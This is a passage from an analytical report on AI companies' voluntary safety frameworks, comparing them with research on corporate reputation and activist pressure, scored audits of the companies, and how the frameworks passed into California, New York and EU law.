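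The nuclear power industry may be a closer comparison. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and it could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and the Commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete hard, and lawmakers have only just begun to attach penalties to the companies' frameworks. Rees studied one industry in detail, without a comparison group, so his findings suggest but don't prove that the threat of a shutdown reduced the risk.

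### Does a good name attract more pressure?

Baron and Diermeier's theory predicts that companies with a reputation for giving in will face more demands. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) studied boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005 to test whether a good reputation protects a company from activists or attracts them.

King and McDonnell found that companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott, as were companies that had made more announcements about their social responsibility in the previous six months. They offer two reasons. A company that advertises its good conduct creates expectations, which make any lapse more noticeable. Activists also want publicity, and a famous company gets them more of it.

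King's other work on boycotts supports the second reason. He studied 133 boycotts of 177 firms that were covered in five national newspapers over the same years, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Boycotts of companies that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired firms attracted more coverage than boycotts of companies that ranked poorly or not at all. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that boycotts rarely hurt revenue and that media attention best predicts whether one succeeds. He gave the example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC, which has little effect on its sales. A company with an admired name has more to lose from bad publicity, even if it loses no customers.

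Newspaper data would show some of this pattern anyway, because a boycott of an obscure company is less likely to make the news and be counted. The finding about announcements is harder to explain by fame alone. But Sharon Gilad points out in a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new research, that announcements may be a poor guide to conduct. If so, activists might be targeting hypocrites rather than unusually responsible firms. Causation might also run the other way, with managers publicising a company's good works because they expect a campaign.

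Gilad found the result troubling, if true, because responsible companies would be pressed to improve further while irresponsible ones would face no pressure. In AI, critics would focus on the companies with the most detailed safety policies, because those policies provide the best material for criticism, and neglect a developer that has promised nothing.

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, studied what happens inside companies after activists challenge them. They randomly selected 300 firms from those that had been in the Fortune 500 at any time between 1993 and 2009. They counted boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues, which activists who own a small amount of stock can submit for a vote at the annual meeting. These proposals almost never pass. Of the 1,181 submitted to the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014, four won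 a majority. Activists use them mainly to draw attention to an issue.

The researchers looked at regular reports on social responsibility and board committees responsible for it, both of which companies adopt partly to defend themselves. Each additional challenge in the previous year raised a company's odds of publishing its first report by about 16% and its odds of creating a committee by about 26%. The 16% estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when tested for an effect in either direction.

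McDonnell and colleagues then tested whether the new structures changed how companies treated later challenges. Under American rules, a company can accept a shareholder proposal, let it go to a vote, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, for permission to exclude it. They scored each company's responses on a scale from −1, if it fought every proposal, to 1, if it agreed to all of them. For each of 121 adoptions of a report or committee, they picked a similar firm for comparison that had been about equally likely to adopt one that year but had not.

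After a year, adopters scored 0.23 higher than if they had followed the matched firms' trend. This is about half a standard deviation, and a gap of similar size remained after four years. But adopters hardly became more open. Their scores rose by less than 0.09, while the matched firms' scores fell by about 0.15. A report or committee seems mainly to have kept companies from becoming more hostile.

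Nike's history fits the pattern. For years it rejected complaints about sweatshops, saying it didn't own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999 and audited them over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it created a board committee and began publishing an annual report. It later agreed to nearly all the social proposals its shareholders submitted.

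This is fairly good evidence against the view that such structures are only for show, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. A new chief executive who wanted better relations with critics might have both created the committee and accepted more proposals, in which case the committee itself had no effect. McDonnell and colleagues checked for one version of this problem and found that adopters' social responsibility ratings had not improved relative to those of the matched firms, which makes a general change of heart a less likely explanation. It also means that companies became more willing to listen to their critics without an outside agency rating their behavior as more responsible.

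The same data give a reason to doubt that openness attracts pressure. The companies that fought activists hardest received an average of 1.46 social proposals a year, compared with 0.63 for the receptive ones, and faced nearly three times as many boycotts. They were also larger and more prominent, which probably explains much of the gap, but the pattern is still the opposite of what we would expect if activists preferred to target responsive companies.

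AI companies have similar structures, including responsible officers, board committees and published frameworks. If the finding applies to them, a framework published to quiet critics could still make a company more receptive to them later, because someone inside now has the job of answering them. The researchers' measure is harder to apply to AI, because companies whose shares are not publicly traded don't receive this kind of shareholder proposal. Fame also explains less about which AI developers are targeted, since the leading ones are all well known. But there are so few of them that a single lawsuit or an outspoken chief executive could determine which company critics focus on, and no statistical method could separate that from the effect of a published policy.

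### How people punish a gap between words and deeds

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) used experiments to study how a broken promise affects people's opinion of a company. Participants learned about a company's statement on social responsibility and about conduct that contradicted it. They judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the misconduct than when it came after.

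The company looked hypocritical whether its statement came before or after the conduct that contradicted it, so a statement could do more harm than silence. People who saw a company as hypocritical also thought it less responsible and liked it less. In further experiments, Wagner and colleagues found that a company could reduce the damage by changing how abstract its statement was, or by preparing people for a possible inconsistency, which they called inoculation.

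A safety framework almost always puts a company in the worse position, because it is meant to commit the company before anything goes wrong. A company could avoid the problem by announcing a policy only after an incident, but that would be too late to prevent the incident. The result gives companies another reason to include an escape clause, since a warning that the promise has limits might work as inoculation. Anthropic lost trust when it dropped its pause commitment despite having an escape clause, which suggests that the warning has to be prominent.

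These experiments establish cause better than the boycott studies, because the researchers controlled what people read and in what order. But they measured participants' opinions of a company they had just read about. A business that has built its work around an AI model may keep paying for it even if it thinks the developer is hypocritical, particularly if the alternatives are worse or no more trustworthy. An employee who joined because of the safety policy might react much more strongly than either the participants or such a business.

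Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, found a comparable penalty in a real market. They studied US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations suffered more in the market after a recall than those with worse ones. The availability of close substitutes also affected the size of the penalty. This is evidence about disappointed expectations rather than hypocrisy, since a reputation for building reliable cars isn't a promise to behave ethically. The study would also be difficult to repeat for AI. A carmaker has to ask customers to bring their cars back, which creates a public record, but an AI company can alter a faulty model on its own servers, and may replace it altogether before anyone has measured the damage.

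Investors may react to how sincere a company seems. The American Marketing Association's *Boycotts or Buycotts* (2020) describes research on companies that take public positions on political and social issues. A company's stock fell by 2% on average when its position clashed strongly with the values of customers, employees and state lawmakers, and could rise by nearly 1% when the position closely matched them. Investors reacted worse when the company seemed more committed. They disliked actions more than statements, and were more negative when the chief executive made the announcement or when the company gave purely moral reasons or acted without other companies.

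A safety commitment has all four of these features if it is costly and an AI company adopts it alone, for moral reasons, and has its chief executive announce it. Investors might therefore punish a company for seeming sincere, even though the public would punish it for being insincere. The comparison is loose because a policy on testing models is less divisive than a stand on a political controversy. A fall in the share price over a few days is also weak evidence of whether the decision was a good one. Still, the comparison suggests why companies prefer to make their commitments jointly and to describe safety as good for business.

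Other research has found that past good conduct can protect a company. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) studied how share prices responded to 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Companies that had previously done things for society at large, such as giving to charity, lost less value. Good treatment of trading partners gave no such protection. The explanation is that people who believe a company means well are more willing to treat a violation as a mistake. *Reputational Buffer or Backlash Accelerant*, a master's thesis by Schartmüller (2026), cites earlier findings that politically neutral good works can shield a company's reputation when its chief executive takes a controversial stand.

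Differences in the kind of good conduct may explain part of the disagreement. An oil spill contradicts a company's pledge to prevent spills but not its charitable donations, which aren't promises about how it will run its main business. AI safety principles are much closer to the pledge because they concern the product that might cause harm, so by this reasoning they should offer less protection than a donation of the same cost.

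McDonnell and King's study of more than 500 employment discrimination lawsuits, described in Kellogg Insight, found that juries were less likely to hold prestigious companies liable, but punished them more heavily when they did. People seem to give an admired company the benefit of the doubt, then judge it more harshly once its guilt is clear.

In AI, that doubt could last a long time because the companies run most of the tests themselves and the results can be inconclusive. A company with a good reputation could therefore benefit from it for years, even if its practice had fallen well short of its policy. It would be penalized only when someone outside the company could show what it had promised and what it had done.

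## Scored audits of AI companies' promises

Several outside groups have compared AI companies' promises with evidence of what the companies have done, and published the results as scores. Three of these audits are detailed enough to analyze. They cover companies' promises to the White House, the wording of their safety frameworks, and their safety work as a whole.

### Eight promises to the White House

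In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. The table gives the average score across all 16 companies.

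| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find flaws and dangerous abilities | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft and leaks | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
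| Watermarking and provenance | Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

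One indicator comes from a promise about "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To pass, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data. The researchers collected what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

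Four companies passed (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Palantir) and twelve failed. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Google passed too, although the published reason doesn't mention weights. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, passed by default because the researchers did not believe that it developed frontier models. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had written that only employees who needed its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools could use them, but it failed because restricting a cloud system is not the same as restricting the weights. Anthropic failed because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically applying them to weights, even though the researchers credited it on a neighbouring indicator with two-party controls meant to protect its weights.

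A slightly different reading of a sentence could have changed some of these results. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, compared with about 50% if they had both scored by tossing a coin.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53% in the preprint and 52% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025. Both abstracts give an average of 17% for weight security, which treats Palantir's three default passes as failures. The preprint's results give 23% because they count those passes, which also raises Palantir's own total from 37% to 47%. Default passes also help explain the 92% for watermarking, because companies whose models don't produce sound or images got full marks. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%, which is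 still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself earned points on two of the 30 indicators, which explains part of the gap, but at most about a fifth. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69% against 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is the selection problem again, and without scores from before 2023, the audit can't show whether the commitments improved anything.

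### Twelve frameworks on paper

Stelling and colleagues, of the research non-profit SaferAI, examined what twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion.

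One criterion, for example, requires a company to state the most risk it will accept. For a biological weapon, it could give a number of deaths or describe a scenario it would not tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Companies could fix many of these shortcomings by copying one another, but they would have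 less to copy in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices would score only 39%.

Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for discretionary wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about decisions as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. The researchers accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. But it leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it kept its promise.

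Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker or less specific without a clear explanation. For example, the draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Someone who read only the final version would not know that xAI had exceeded thresholds it once proposed. The researchers point out that outsiders struggle to distinguish a sensible correction from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

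### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its summer edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, journalism and a questionnaire. They organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, including model testing, existing harms and whistleblower protection.

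Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so reviewers could weigh the same evidence differently. It converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the area scores.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (a C). The institute's table gives OpenAI a C but its text gives a C+, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's grade fell from the previous winter's C+. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French developer Mistral (0.33) failed.

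Even the leading companies had large gaps. None of the nine had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model would help people cause harm, the kind of test that would best show whether a model had crossed a weapons threshold. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid their outside testers. The companies scored lowest on what the institute calls existential safety, which includes plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and none got more than a D+ in that area.

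The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of a "moving goalpost" because all four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. According to one reviewer, OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may relax its commitments when a rival does, one company's decision can weaken the others' obligations too.

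Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises open-weight developers, which let customers download their models. Those customers decide how to train and deploy the models, and can add whatever controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can inspect them.

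Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a developer stops customers from removing its safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the weights. Standard safety tests also measure a model before customers have added their own controls. But an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other developer. Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. Alibaba, which also releases open-weight models, got a better grade.

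### What the scores measure

Nine companies appear in at least two of the audits.

| Company | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
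| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every audit, but the audits aren't fully independent. They draw on many of the same company documents, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. The scores also depend heavily on the standard used. SaferAI compared Anthropic's framework with those in nuclear power and aviation and gave it 34%, whereas the institute's panel gave it a B−. Anthropic had rewritten the framework between the two assessments, but reviewers thought the rewrite weakened its commitments, so it probably doesn't explain the better grade.

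The audits also differ in how they score missing disclosures. Wang and colleagues failed a company if they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still get a zero for not describing how, even though the researchers acknowledge that publishing too much about security could undermine it. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights, one of the most important safeguards, out of its index because companies so rarely disclose it.

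A company can avoid being scored by not publishing a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and none of them appears in the ranking. Cohere, which published the framework it had promised, ranked last.

A good score for a company's written policy may also be weak evidence of its conduct. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can earn marks for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. A company can also ignore what it wrote. xAI had committed to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that summarises such information. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works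 with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The Future of Life Institute's panel examined conduct more closely. It considered lawsuits and safety incidents, and it marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though the company's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. But the institute could not verify companies' official reports about themselves and had to assume they were true, which is a serious weakness in an audit of whether companies keep their promises.

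Graders also have their own views. Axios noted that several of the panel's members share strong concerns about advanced AI. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, David Krueger, one of the reviewers, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Some of these views are part of the index, which has an indicator for whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that sincerely thinks such fears are exaggerated will lose marks for that opinion.

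The grades may still be right, since people who study catastrophic risks may have good reasons to worry about them. A panel more sceptical of those risks might not have graded xAI any higher, because users had reportedly made sexual images of minors with its chatbot. But it might have given less weight to existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking.

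### Are the companies that promise most criticised most?

The four companies accused of moving the goalposts also have the four highest grades in the index, partly because a company can only retreat from a position it has taken. Military work is a more revealing case, because the reviewers explicitly weighed it only against Anthropic, which still refused to support domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI was offering its systems to the military "without ideological constraints". King and McDonnell similarly found that boycotts more often targeted companies that had advertised their good conduct.

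Companies that publish little give critics less to assess. The institute makes three identically worded recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek: publish a framework, do more safety research and set up a whistleblowing policy. Its advice to OpenAI is much more pointed, and includes removing executives' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

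High and low scorers received hardly different amounts of criticism, though. The top three companies each received four recommendations and the other six received three. Some of the harshest comments were about low scorers, such as the "gaping holes" that one reviewer saw in xAI's testing. The panel faulted the leaders largely for inconsistency and the low scorers for neglect, and journalists may find inconsistency more newsworthy. Axios led its report with the retreat from safety pledges and put the three failing grades further down. One article is weak evidence, and the leaders are famous enough to attract attention anyway. A proper test would count criticism across many outlets and allow for each company's prominence.

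Criticism also had little visible effect on Anthropic's score. The company got a C+ in winter 2025, dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and got another C+ that summer. It may have improved enough in other areas to offset this, and the institute had added two indicators in the meantime. Reviewers condemned the company for weakening its promises but still ranked it above companies that had promised much less. A company that cared only about its rank would do better to publish a detailed policy and later weaken it than to publish nothing.

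### Has a score changed what any company does?

The evidence that these audits influence companies is thin. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He took it as a sign that they care that more than half had completed the questionnaire, compared with little or no interest at first. But Tegmark has an interest in believing that the index works, and a company can answer questions without making its models safer. Answering also improves a company's score, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Participation has not grown everywhere, since xAI responded for the previous edition but not for this one.

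Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and testing its models more thoroughly, but the index may not have prompted these changes. Meta had also changed its leadership, and legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States. Either could explain the improvement on its own.

Companies and their auditors can disagree widely about the companies' progress. Meta claimed to have met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce, a business software company, cited its rewards programme for people who find security flaws but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers were more impressed by a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about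 each. Such a page makes a company easier to check, though the company still chooses what to put on it.

The clearest case of an auditor influencing a company's text is G42, where SaferAI's influence came from helping with the drafting rather than from giving a bad score. Scores may also work indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that ranks technology companies on digital rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information to use. If AI scores work the same way, their main users will be the activists in Baron's theory, who can threaten a company's reputation more effectively when they can cite a ranking.

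Researchers could test the direct effect too. Stelling and colleagues gave every company a specific suggestion for improvement on each of the 65 criteria, 780 in all. Researchers could check which of these appear in later versions of the frameworks, then set aside those that new laws would have required anyway. They would need to be careful about dates, as Anthropic's history shows. SaferAI gave its top score to a version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pause commitment, which the company removed in the next major version. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse this decision. Four months later Anthropic delayed the training of its next model, which is the kind of step the reviewers wanted. But Amodei had been calling for the whole industry to slow down since September, so the delay could easily have happened without the index.

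## Tracing company policies into rivals' policies and into law

Policies and laws have dates and specific wording, so researchers can look for one company's phrases and numbers in a rival's later policy or in a statute. Anthropic claims a good deal of influence on both. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the original, and that the principles behind these policies had helped to inform early AI law, including in California, New York and the EU.

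### The first three frameworks

The order of publication does not always show where an idea originated. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of such policies a week later, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach when it announced its policy, so the two organisations had evidently discussed the idea before either published anything.

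OpenAI said in late October 2023 that it was preparing a policy on catastrophic risks, and released its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, which is longer than "a few months" usually means. The table compares the first version of each.

| Provision | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
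|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) | Four grades of risk, from low to critical, in each of four areas | "Critical capability levels" in four areas |
| When to test again | At every fourfold rise in effective compute | At every twofold rise | At every sixfold rise |
| Safeguards | Security and deployment standards for each level | Tighter security and limits on deployment as the grade rises | Graded lists of security and deployment measures, to be matched to thresholds later |
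| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or release | No release at "high", no further development at "critical" | Put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols" |

The row on testing is the best evidence of a connection. All three companies timed their tests by multiples of *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training methods, so that a more efficient method counts as extra computing power. Companies worried about dangerous models could each have come up with thresholds and safeguards independently, but they are less likely to have independently chosen the same unusual quantity for timing tests. Each chose a different multiple, so they were adapting a shared idea rather than copying a finished text.

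By the time of Google DeepMind's version, the pause had become optional.

### What the later frameworks kept

The signatories of the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR's list of published frameworks, dated two days before the summit opened, included Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as well as the first three companies.

The later documents mostly kept the outline of thresholds and safeguards, but they were much less likely to keep the arrangements that would let somebody check the company's decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they examined 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer, as Anthropic does, was also 0%. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards for future models without specifying them. Most scored near zero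 on looking for risks not yet identified, so they had also copied the practice of working from a fixed list of dangers.

Anthropic's policy changed while rivals were imitating it. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, by the time a model reached ASL-3. It had dropped that promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, so a rival that copied the newer policy would not have copied the deadline. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy then in force contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign" tests the original had called for. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

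Some companies imitated safeguards as well as documents. Anthropic says that several companies now use classifiers to block bioweapons material, much as it does. Its current policy also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if Anthropic has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. The new promise could lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, whereas the older escape clause could only lead it to weaken them. However, Anthropic decides what counts as strong evidence and a comparable cost.

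### Did the companies copy Anthropic?

Similar policies can have a common source. METR is an obvious candidate because it had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic before either published a framework. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI could therefore have taken ideas directly from METR, and would probably have written something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing.

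In October 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the later one in Seoul, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. It also issued guidance that included "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind later described its framework as informed by the broader conversation on that subject, using the British term instead of Anthropic's. Even the second and third frameworks therefore appeared after a government had taken an interest.

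The Seoul deadline explains when most of the later companies published, but not what they wrote. The main elements requested in the Seoul text were already in the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Those elements most likely passed from METR and the early companies to the British and Korean governments that hosted the summit, and then to the other companies. Anthropic can claim to have shown that a company could adopt such a policy, but it probably did not cause eleven others to do so.

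Amodei describes another way for policies to spread, which would leave little trace in any text. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its practices to say so to the companies they turned down. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but Amodei is an interested party. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters.

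Researchers could test Amodei's claim by comparing rivals that lost many recruits to Anthropic with rivals that lost few. If he is right, the rivals that lost many should have adopted Anthropic's practices sooner. Nobody outside the companies has the hiring records needed, and comparing so few companies would give only weak evidence anyway.

### How frameworks entered the law

The link to legislation is easier to document. When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, it included a finding that major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Lawmakers therefore knew they were making an existing practice compulsory, although the finding doesn't single out Anthropic.

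Three sets of rules now build on company safety frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter specifies what a framework must contain.

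| Rules | What the company must disclose | Who enforces them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Its framework, to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Its framework, to the public, and a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
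| New York, RAISE Act | Its framework, to the public, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | The state's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53's framework rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must write a framework that covers required subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models' weights. It must publish the framework and comply with it. The state can fine a company just for breaking the rules in its own framework.

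If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, Anthropic could have violated it by missing its own testing deadline by three days. A company that had set no deadline would not have faced that risk. The law therefore places heavier duties on companies that make more precise promises. Outside groups have already accused companies of breaching the law.

The fine is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for the smallest company these rules cover. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's. In terms of the theory section's worked model, California has raised the penalty for breaking a promise, but not by enough to make a company keep an expensive one. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

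A company can also change its policy, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This partly provides the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't stop a company from promising less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

Anthropic has written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. A company that does this can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only what it is sure to deliver into the legal one. That may be good for the voluntary policy, because lawyers have less reason to remove risky promises from it. But the promises the public knows best may then be harder for a state to enforce. A prosecutor might argue that the law covers both documents, and no court has settled the question.

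### What companies asked lawmakers for

Companies' positions on particular bills help show whether they wanted their policies to become law. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed and how much it spent, but usually not whether it wanted a bill to pass or what changes it sought. Public letters are more informative, though companies write them with an audience in mind.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, went further than SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic at first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made some of these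 changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Earlier that year, OpenAI had proposed that the federal government override state AI laws for companies that joined a voluntary partnership.

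That proposal is the clearest example of a company trying to exchange a voluntary arrangement for freedom from state law. It fits the theory of regulatory pre-emption much better than anything in the frameworks does. Anthropic's record is harder to classify. It sought to weaken the enforcement of SB 1047, which would have burdened it, and then supported the less demanding SB 53. This behavior is consistent with trying to raise rivals' costs, but also with sincerely wanting its own approach to become the minimum.

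The companies differ more clearly on federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had argued publicly against the ban. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. A rival network, Leading the Future, favoured a single national framework over state laws and had raised more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's donation was his own, so it is only indirect evidence of OpenAI's position.

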